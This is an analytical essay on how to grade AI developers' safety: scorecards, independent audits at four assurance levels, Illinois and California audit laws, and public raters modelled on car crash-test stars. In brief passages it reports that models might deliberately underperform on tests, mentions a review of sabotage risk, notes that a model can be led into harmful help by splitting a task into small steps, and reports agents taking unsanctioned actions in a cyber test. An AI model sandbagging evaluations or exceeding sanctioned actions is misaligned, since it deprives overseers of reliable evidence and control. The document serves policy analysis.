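A yes-or-no indicator also needs a rule for companies it doesn't apply to. Four of the 30 indicators deal with marking or detecting AI-generated images and audio. Eight companies, half of the total, made no models that produce either, and they all got full marks on these four indicators. That gave each of them 13 percentage points without having to do anything, the same as Apple's total score. The researchers acknowledge that many companies met these indicators "vacuously", and they recommend that governments match commitments to what each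 company does.

The scoring could be generous in other ways too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers' rule was to credit helpful steps even when the company's other behaviour contradicted them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, by contrast, marked down Meta's whistleblowing policy because of what the company had done in practice. Meta could call those reviewers inconsistent, and the charge would be hard to disprove. But they could take account of contradictory behaviour, an important factor that the White House study's rules required its scorers to overlook.

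### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, another scorecard with weighted criteria, largely by himself. He launched it in 2024 without funding or an organisation behind it and, according to his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, relaunched it with a new scorecard on 26 May 2025. Readers could click on a company, a category or a single score to see the basis for the scoring.

Stein-Perlman was unusually frank about his own numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the site's relaunch, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers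 added that readers can use the numbers as a guide to the text, starting with the categories where companies differ most.

Another reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. It's a good question. SaferAI's scale defines 50% on a single criterion, but nothing explains what an overall score of 18% means, beyond ranking that company below one with 34%.

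Stein-Perlman had already run into a limit of written criteria with the first version. A reader said that Google seemed to have better security than OpenAI or Anthropic. He had the same impression, but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. A panel of experts could have given Google a higher grade, but outsiders would have had to trust that the panel was right.

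AI Lab Watch has been unmaintained since September 2025. A scorecard that depends on one person is inexpensive to run and independent, but it ends when that person moves on. AI Lab Watch's findings have lasted better than its scores. Stelling and colleagues, for example, cite it for the comparison between Grok 4 and the limits xAI abandoned.

### Could a stranger reproduce the scores?

The White House study offers the best evidence on this. Two of its researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator as yes or no, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. Even with only two possible scores, someone else working from the same documents would probably disagree with the published ones fairly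 often.

SaferAI's seven-step scale leaves more room for disagreement, and its study has no comparable figure. One researcher did the first round of scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a score of 50% is less likely to give 25%. So an outsider can easily check any one score, but probably couldn't reproduce all 780 from the frameworks and checklists alone.

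Checking is still worth a lot. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for how well companies protect their trained models from theft, 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The second can't be right. The commitment has three indicators, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none of the other five got full marks. Even if all five had met two of the three indicators, the average would be

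$$\frac{5 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{16} \approx 20.8\%.$$

The study also lists Adobe at 36.7%, but the averages it reports for all sixteen companies, for those outside the Frontier Model Forum, and for those that signed in September 2023 are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. These errors are small and don't affect the main findings, and the researchers have released every individual score, so anyone can find the correct figure. Outsiders can't check a panel's average this way when the individual grades are confidential.

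This openness takes a lot of work. When companies updated their frameworks during the assessment, SaferAI had to rescore the affected criteria. Wang and colleagues used a search tool to help find evidence but still reviewed hundreds of documents by hand. They describe their study as a one-off, and its evidence stops at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute asks much less of its volunteer reviewers, which may be one reason it can publish new grades twice a year.

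Improving the criteria will not reveal evidence that companies keep private. In August 2026 GuideLight AI Standards graded five companies on six internal safeguards, about which public documents contain little information. In the White House study, Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies to say publicly that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Others may have had one without disclosing it, and Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about security could weaken it.

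## The case for auditors with access inside the company

People who favour audits think scorecards rely on the wrong evidence. A grade based on public documents depends on what a developer publishes, so the developer can raise it by hiring a better policy writer. Many companies in the White House study scored zero on security because they had published too little about it. An auditor could find out how good their security is by inspecting the systems, reading incident records and interviewing security staff.

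Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't fully solve this problem. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, because an account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help that person. Brundage and colleagues also expect public evidence to become less informative. A developer might use its most dangerous system only inside the company, where outsiders can't test it, and more capable models might deliberately do badly on tests.

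Some evidence suggests that access helps. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Some people who grade companies from public documents also support audits. The proposal's 48 authors include Robert Trager, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's study of safety frameworks. Others work for METR, which already does this kind of assessment and would be an obvious candidate to do more.

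### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about the system it covers and still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might approve a public chatbot while the company's staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Combining safe parts can also create risks, since a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with the same task when other software breaks it into small steps. A company may also protect its product well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could run it without any of the safeguards. At least two leading developers have had AI research stolen.

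An audit would therefore cover three things:

- *Models and systems*, including unreleased models, special versions for particular customers, and the filters around them.
- *Computing hardware*, including how the company uses it. If the records don't account for a large share of the computing power, the company may have trained a model that it hasn't disclosed.
- *Governance*, meaning who decides on a release, what pressures they face, and whether staff describe the same process as the written policy.

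The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover risks including misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Outside testers currently do much less than this. In late 2025, most had only an ordinary user's access. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and paid little attention to how the company was run. The proposal deals mainly with models that developers keep on their own servers. An auditor needs less help to test a model that anyone can download, but has different safeguards to check.

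### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and people reading its results need to know how long it took. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Time | Access | What a reader could conclude | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Testing found no glaring problem in this system | Undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
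| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to the main systems, samples of training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | In the areas checked, the company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not checked, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | No major training run or release escaped the auditors | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
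| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to its limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher audit level means more confidence in the audit's findings, not a safer company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The levels are easy to misread, and a company could advertise its level as if it were a safety grade.

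Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. At AAL-1, a small team tests the model for three weeks through the interface that customers' software uses. The auditors can switch off the filters that block dangerous answers, read the model's reasoning, and try test questions that the developer has never seen. If the model fails every test, they can report that they found no evidence of the ability. But a more skilled team might have got better results from the same model, or the developer might be using a more capable one internally. The auditors must take the developer's word for most of what they didn't test.

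At AAL-3, the auditors can study the model's inner workings and have the right to examine any other system in the company. They watch decisions about training and release as they happen, and they compare computing records with the list of models they know about. They could then conclude that the claim holds for every major model the developer has trained, including those it never released. Their conclusion would lapse automatically if the developer made an important change, such as connecting the model to new hacking tools. The remaining doubt is mainly about elaborate deception by the company and weaknesses nobody in the industry knows of yet.

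At AAL-1, auditors still largely take the company's statements at face value, which is one of the main complaints about scorecards. The claim that auditors can rate what a company does is convincing only at AAL-2, where they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Even at that level, they would be more likely to catch carelessness than fraud.

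Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were unsure about both. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

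### Keeping auditors independent

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own shares in the audited company, and nobody's pay could depend on the audit's result. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before joining a company they had audited, and a company's employees would wait before joining its auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

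Other rules would protect the auditors' work. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditors would keep a record of its comments. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. The developer would promise not to train its models on the auditors' test questions, and the auditors could plant marker text in them to detect cheating.

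The small size of the industry makes some of these rules hard to apply. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees counts as a threat to its independence. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%, but the Future of Life Institute's latest Index covers only nine developers. The firm could take on other kinds of clients, but the proposal accepts that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

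### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers will need an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires one. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, the state House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

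The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the fullest account of the audit duty, though this is the engrossed bill, which predates the signed law. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost even the smallest of these companies less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, so cost is not a strong objection.

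The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people who understand the safety of advanced models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But the text doesn't set a level of assurance, and its access rules don't mention interviewing staff or testing models. How much the auditors examine will depend on what they insist on seeing and what developers accept as necessary.

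The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The redacted copy also goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

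The public will see findings, but the developer writes the summary and decides what to remove. It may redact only to protect certain things, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask to see the report, but under the engrossed text the developer may make the same redactions for them. An official who suspects that a developer is hiding an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret may have no easy way to check.

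The findings will be only partly comparable. Some duties are identical for every large developer, such as publishing a justification within 30 days of an important change to its safety framework, and a reader could easily compare companies on those. But the central duty is to follow a framework that the developer wrote itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including dangerous abilities, safeguards and internal use of models, but lets the developer decide how strict to be. It doesn't require a score or any other common scale.

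### California's voluntary approach

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028, taking account of an auditor's expertise, independence and conflicts of interest.

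Developers do have some reason to hire a designated auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The public gets much less from the law. Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance, but the report doesn't have to include findings about any company.

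An earlier version of the bill would have been more useful to scorecards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described plans for a state commission that would set minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that did substantially better. Even two tiers would have separated companies that only obey the law from those that do more. The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standards. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists a group called Fathom as the bill's source, and a co-author of the auditing proposal works there.

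The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before offering or carrying out any state-required audit of AI controls. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work, and from assigning anyone who helped run a company's relevant systems in the past year to audit that company. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars this only during the audit.

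An auditor's report under AB 1405 must list deficiencies and anything the auditor couldn't examine. This would be very useful to a scorecard, but the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company. The state will publish the auditor's name, qualifications and procedures, but readers won't learn anything about the audited company from these.

### How audits and scorecards could work together

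An auditor checks one company against a standard and reports where it falls short, but doesn't rank it against others as a scorecard usually does. This difference matters a lot when companies set their own standards. Take the invented developers Alder and Birch again. Alder's framework promises ten safety tests before each release, but the company runs nine. Birch promises four and runs all four. Birch's auditor could report full compliance while Alder's reports a deviation, even though Alder ran more than twice as many tests. A scorecard that counted deviations would rank Birch first and encourage every developer to promise less.

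A better scorecard would rate how demanding each framework is, as SaferAI does, and use the audits to check whether the company follows it. It could also report the level of assurance, the areas that auditors couldn't examine, and whether the company has fixed the problems found a year earlier. The amount of redaction might also be useful, although a company with more genuine secrets would look worse.

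Scorecards could also help auditors. Auditors could use SaferAI's 65 criteria as a ready-made list of what a good framework should contain, and they could look first at security if a company scored low on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's policies, the rules that apply to it, its lead auditor and its latest audit conclusions. An independent oversight body would run the tracker and update it after important changes. The tracker would give readers most of what they want from a scorecard, and nobody would have to choose weights.

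Companies may fix problems before the auditors publish anything, which is good for safety and probably the main reason for a company to cooperate. But two companies could then receive equally clean reports when one had no problems and the other had a dozen until the week before publication. A scorecard would need to include the problems the auditors first found as well as those that remained at the end.

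### The main objections

Some people worry that an auditor with access to a model could leak it, or carry one developer's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. AI auditors could work on company premises, use monitored computers, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. In a project with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, engineers have also tried secure hardware that lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets. So far they have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The Illinois text allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying.

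These answers should satisfy most companies, but they help readers less. Limits on auditors' notes make it harder for another auditor to check the work, and the public still has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. These drawbacks may be worth accepting to get evidence that goes beyond a company's description of itself.

Auditors are also scarce. The job requires knowledge of AI testing, security and corporate governance, and sometimes of biology or nuclear weapons. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders who disclose their holdings join an audit but not lead it. A lead auditor could also bring together specialists from several organisations, such as accounting firms and companies that test computer security. This seems workable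 for a few large developers. The timing is awkward, though, because Illinois's audits begin on the day California's criteria for expert auditors are due, and a year before California's register opens.

The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing advanced AI. Their proposal offers a partial answer, since an auditor can verify whether a developer ran its promised tests before a release even if experts disagree about which tests it should have run. Judging whether the tests were good enough is much harder. California's legislators seem to have understood this, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois lets each developer define its own danger thresholds, so its first audits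 could reveal much more about whether developers keep their promises than about whether they promised enough.

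## The case for ratings issued by a public body

The Illinois law leaves developers with a lot of control over their own audits. People who favour a public rater would take that control away. A public body can have a legal right to see documents and test models, so a developer couldn't protect its grade by refusing to cooperate. The body doesn't depend on clients or donors. It could also penalise a bad grade, for example with a fine or the loss of government contracts.

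A public body could also treat companies alike more easily, because it could demand the same security records from every developer. The Future of Life Institute can't make companies answer its survey, and an auditor sees only the companies that hire it.

Governments already act on their own judgements of AI safety, often without a public standard. Claims Journal (2026) reported that US export controls in June led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. If officials had published criteria and grades beforehand, the companies would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether the government was being fair.

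### Who has proposed one

Few people seem to have proposed a public body that would grade AI developers against each other. The better-known proposals are for regulators or testing bodies, which could publish grades but wouldn't have to.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. A board of independent technical experts would review AI models under federal oversight, and the industry would pay for it. He based the idea on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, although Claims Journal found it unclear what assessments the plan would involve or who would fund them. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's version. Their support makes it more likely to happen, but a body funded by the companies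 it rates would lack one of the main advantages of a public rater.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a UK regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release, and step in when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a regulator would have most of the evidence it needed to issue a rating.

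A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, for which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, to bring in government-sponsored research centres as assessors, because they know the subject and don't depend on developers for money. This would make mistakes less likely, but the benchmark would remain classified. Secret grades can guide officials, but they put no public pressure on developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had also not released its voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August.

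### How the crash-test stars work

The best-known public safety rating in the US is probably the five-star rating for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, runs it under the New Car Assessment Program. *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the programme worked at the time.

A 1972 law required the government to tell buyers how well cars protect people in a crash, and testing began in 1978. NHTSA first published numerical injury scores, then switched to stars after congressional committees asked it to explain the results better.

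By 2005 there were three tests:

- *Frontal crash.* The car hits a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour, which is like a head-on crash between two identical cars at that speed.
- *Side crash.* A barrier weighing about 3,000 pounds hits the driver's side at 38.5 miles per hour.
- *Rollover.* The stars depend mainly on how top-heavy the car is. NHTSA divides the distance between the left and right wheels by twice the height of the centre of gravity. A driving test can change the result by up to half a star.

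Both crash tests were 5 miles per hour faster than the legally required ones, to show differences between cars that all met the legal minimum. The programme had no pass mark.

To calculate the frontal stars, NHTSA measured the forces on the head and chest of a crash-test dummy and used data on human injuries to convert them into a probability of serious injury. Suppose the forces imply a 10% chance of a serious head injury and a 5% chance of a serious chest injury. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

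$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.05) = 14.5\%.$$

A car gets more stars the lower this chance is, so the stars correspond to a real-world risk, unlike SaferAI's percentages. Nobody has similar data for converting an AI developer's test results into a probability of disaster.

NHTSA also buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse to take part or supply a specially strengthened car. The same approach would work for AI models that anyone can use, but not for unreleased models or a company's internal safeguards. The car programme was inexpensive. In the 2004 financial year it ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million, and its crash ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold.

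Getting the stars to buyers was harder. NHTSA printed only 25,000 brochures for the 2004 models, while the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which used the test results in its own ratings, reached over 13.5 million people a month. Now the stars must appear on a label on every new car at the point of sale, according to the Data Rescue Project's *New Car Assessment Program* (2025). Buyers can therefore see the rating without looking for it or knowing that it exists.

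Car buyers can misread crash-test star ratings. The frontal test simulates a crash with an identical car, so GAO says the results are comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. If a small car with five stars collides with a large pickup with four, the car may protect its driver less well than the pickup does.

### When almost every car got four or five stars

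By 2005 most cars were getting four or five stars. This was partly a success, since GAO thought the programme had helped to make cars safer, but it left buyers with little to compare and manufacturers with little reason to improve. NHTSA was also raising the speed of the legally required frontal test to 35 miles per hour, the speed already used in the rating. California's SB 53 has a similar effect on AI scorecards, because an indicator that gives credit for publishing a safety framework is of little use once every large developer has to publish one.

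NHTSA announced a review in 2007 and introduced tougher ratings, with an overall score, for 2011 models. *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010) reported that only two of the first 33 models tested got five stars overall. Another 28 got four, so the new system made the top grade scarce but still gave most models the same score.

The effect didn't last. ISHN's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019) reported that 98% of tested vehicles were getting four or five stars. In 2021 Congress ordered a comprehensive update. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Feds Take Baby Step Towards Maybe Possibly Improving the Car Safety Rating* (2023), NHTSA proposed new tests two years later of how well cars protect pedestrians, but the results wouldn't affect the stars. The agency said leaving the stars alone would speed up adoption. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which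 represents carmakers, notes that NHTSA added new crash-avoidance tests in 2024 and updated the programme to cover pedestrian protection, again without stars that would make cars easy to compare.

The programme has lasted nearly fifty years and its grade appears on every new car, but the grade became much less informative over that time. The revised star ratings came about five years after GAO's criticism. That would be far too slow for AI, where a developer may revise its safety framework several times in a year. A public rater of AI developers would need a duty to review its criteria on fixed dates, preferably every year.

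### What the insurers did differently

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. By 2005 it was ahead of the government in several ways. In its frontal test, only about 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, because most real frontal crashes involve only part of the front. This checks the strength of the car's structure, whereas the government's test mainly checks the seat belts and airbags.

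The insurers had also noticed that in serious side crashes, people's heads often hit the other vehicle, particularly if it was a pickup or SUV. In 2003 they introduced a side test with a barrier shaped like the front of one of these vehicles and dummies the size of small women. NHTSA's side test used a lower barrier and dummies the size of an average man. NHTSA also measured the force on the head, but didn't count it in the star rating.

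The insurers had good reason to be demanding, because they pay when people get hurt. NHTSA had to be more cautious. It usually asked for public comments before changing the programme, and its policy was to change the legal standards first. These steps protect manufacturers from arbitrary decisions, but they also make it easier to delay a harder test.

The insurers' record is a good argument against making a public body the only rater. Their tests showed buyers and Congress what the government was missing, even though the government controlled the label. AI doesn't yet have a similar group of companies that have paid for accidents for decades and would profit from preventing them.

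### What the British and American institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. It tests leading models before release and works with developers to improve them. According to techUK (2024), it isn't a regulator and doesn't intend its tests to label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and developers still decide whether to release their models. The institute thinks the science is too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

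This is a reason for caution about grades, but not a decisive one. Crash-test stars only compare cars under the same conditions, and don't certify that a car is safe either. The institute could in principle compare AI models in the same way.

The institute does sometimes publish results about named models. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cyber test, with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But the public can't count on learning which companies let the institute test their models. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, the minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*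 (2026) records. The government already knows whether a developer gives access before release, which would be one of the simplest indicators to include in a public rating.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which outside raters could rarely get.

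NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* shows what a public tester can add. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's evaluation, which included some tests that weren't public, put it level with a model released eight months earlier. NIST chose the tests before seeing the results and published its method, including the equal weights it gave to five subject areas. A safety rating would need the same protections. But this evaluation compared abilities such as coding and mathematics, which don't show how careful a developer is.

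Newer American projects are also about models. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, which developed the test with the centre, tried it on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A safety rating could use such a result, provided that the rater also checked the safeguards the developer had added around the model.

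### What the laws already supply

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, it can demand information from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and fine them. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The office could score these frameworks much as SaferAI does, but with the power to ask developers what a vague sentence means. However, the frameworks it receives are not necessarily public.

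The frameworks published under California's SB 53 must also cover the use of models inside the company, and large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. These laws, the institutes' tests and Illinois's audits would give a public rater useful information to start with.

| What a rating needs | What exists already | What is missing |
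|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published under state laws; sent to the EU's AI Office under the Code | An agreed view of how demanding a framework should be |
| Records of incidents | Reports to state governments | A way to allow for how hard each company looks for incidents |
| Tests of models | British and American tests, by agreement with developers | A right of access, the same tests for everyone, and regular publication |
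| Evidence of security | Scattered company statements | Inspections with comparable results |
| Checks on whether companies keep their promises | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | A common scale, and limits on what companies may redact |
| Consequences | Fines in California and the EU | A link between a grade and a fine, contract or licence |

A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a rater that simply counted incident reports would penalize companies for monitoring well.

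The gaps in the last column are mostly in standards and institutions, which take longer to build than a reporting system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a regulatory proposal from OpenAI, which covers the overriding of state laws in much more detail than measurement methods, danger thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing. Consequences for a poor grade may be easier to add. NIST says the American centre has an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing, so a good grade could eventually become a condition of selling to the government.

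### Where in government to put the rater

NHTSA and both AI institutes belong to the executive, as does the White House budget office, which ran PART. An executive body can draw on government experts, classified information and purchasing power, but ministers or the president can decide who runs it and what it publishes. When the American centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The evaluation may well have been accurate, but a rating is hard to present as neutral when a minister promotes it this way.

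The centre's recent history is more worrying. It lost a director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre did help to write voluntary guidance on AI incidents, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. But because that guidance is addressed to all companies, it doesn't embarrass any of them, as test results might.

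A legislature's own watchdog doesn't answer to the ministers whose work it examines. GAO examined the crash-test programme at a Senate committee's request, and GAO says NHTSA attributed its later review largely to the problems GAO had raised. But GAO was checking NHTSA's work rather than testing cars itself. Watchdogs of this kind mainly examine government, as Congress does with its scorecard on federal technology, and would need new powers and specialists to grade private AI developers. They also need access to the public testers. In September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the AI Security Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

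An independent agency would probably be the best place for the grading itself. A law could give its leaders fixed terms, require it to publish on set dates, and let it demand the same evidence from every developer. Funding would still be a problem, because a hostile government could cut an annual budget, and if the agency depends on fees, as in Hassabis's plan, the rated companies will want a say in how it spends them. A compulsory fee set in law would be safer than either, and the legislature's watchdog could check every few years that the grades still distinguish good developers from bad ones.

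## Do the grades measure safety, or mislead?

A safety grade is useful only if developers with better grades are safer. Critics doubt that they are, including a rated company, some readers of scorecards, and some of the reviewers who award the grades. They complain that the grades reward paperwork, suit some kinds of company badly, reassure people who should be worried, and come from campaigners.

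### Grades for paperwork

A developer's grade depends heavily on what it has written down, and writing a policy doesn't make a model safer. In the AI Safety Index, for example, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got a D- for safety frameworks instead of an F, though neither has ever published one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams.

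The same domain also shows that the panel gives little credit for written policies alone. xAI published a framework and got a D, just one step above the two companies without one. The reviewers noticed that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act when a model crossed a danger threshold, so they called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". In risk assessment, they graded only the tests companies had already run, ignoring any that were merely promised. They also found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match the companies' policies.

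The complaint is much stronger against a rating such as SaferAI's, which is based only on developers' frameworks, than against the Index. But frameworks matter more than they used to, because California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and detailed promises give the state something to enforce.

The complaint does apply to the Index in one respect, because most of what the reviewers know about a company's tests comes from the company's own reports. The White House's PART scores had the same weakness. Reviewers can easily discount an empty promise but have little chance of spotting a false claim about a test.

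### Companies that give their models away

When AFP asked Mistral about coming last, the company said the Index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which took the top three places, mostly keep their models on their own servers. Once an open model is released, its developer can't watch how people use it, tighten its filters or take it back.

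Some of the Index clearly does suit closed models better. One indicator asks whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is close to impossible when the customer has the whole model. But this indicator is one of nine in its domain. If reviewers weight the nine equally, going from zero to full marks on it would add

$$\frac{4.0}{9 \times 6} \approx 0.07$$

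to a company's overall score. Mistral would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, still a failing grade and still behind DeepSeek's 0.47.

Most of the other indicators apply to any developer. Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test its models for dangerous abilities. Testing matters even more for an open model, because the developer can't recall it. The Index also gives credit for letting outside researchers use a model, which the maker of an open model does automatically.

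FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP in response to Mistral that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" about its survey and never heard back. That explains why the reviewers had little evidence, but it doesn't show whether the indicators were fair. FLI could address the fairness complaint by leaving out indicators that don't apply to a company. The study of White House commitments gave full marks for them instead, but FLI shouldn't do that, because it would reward companies for not making a product.

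### False assurance

Critics also worry that grades look more certain than they are, and that the top-ranked company will advertise its rank. One of FLI's reviewers warned about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

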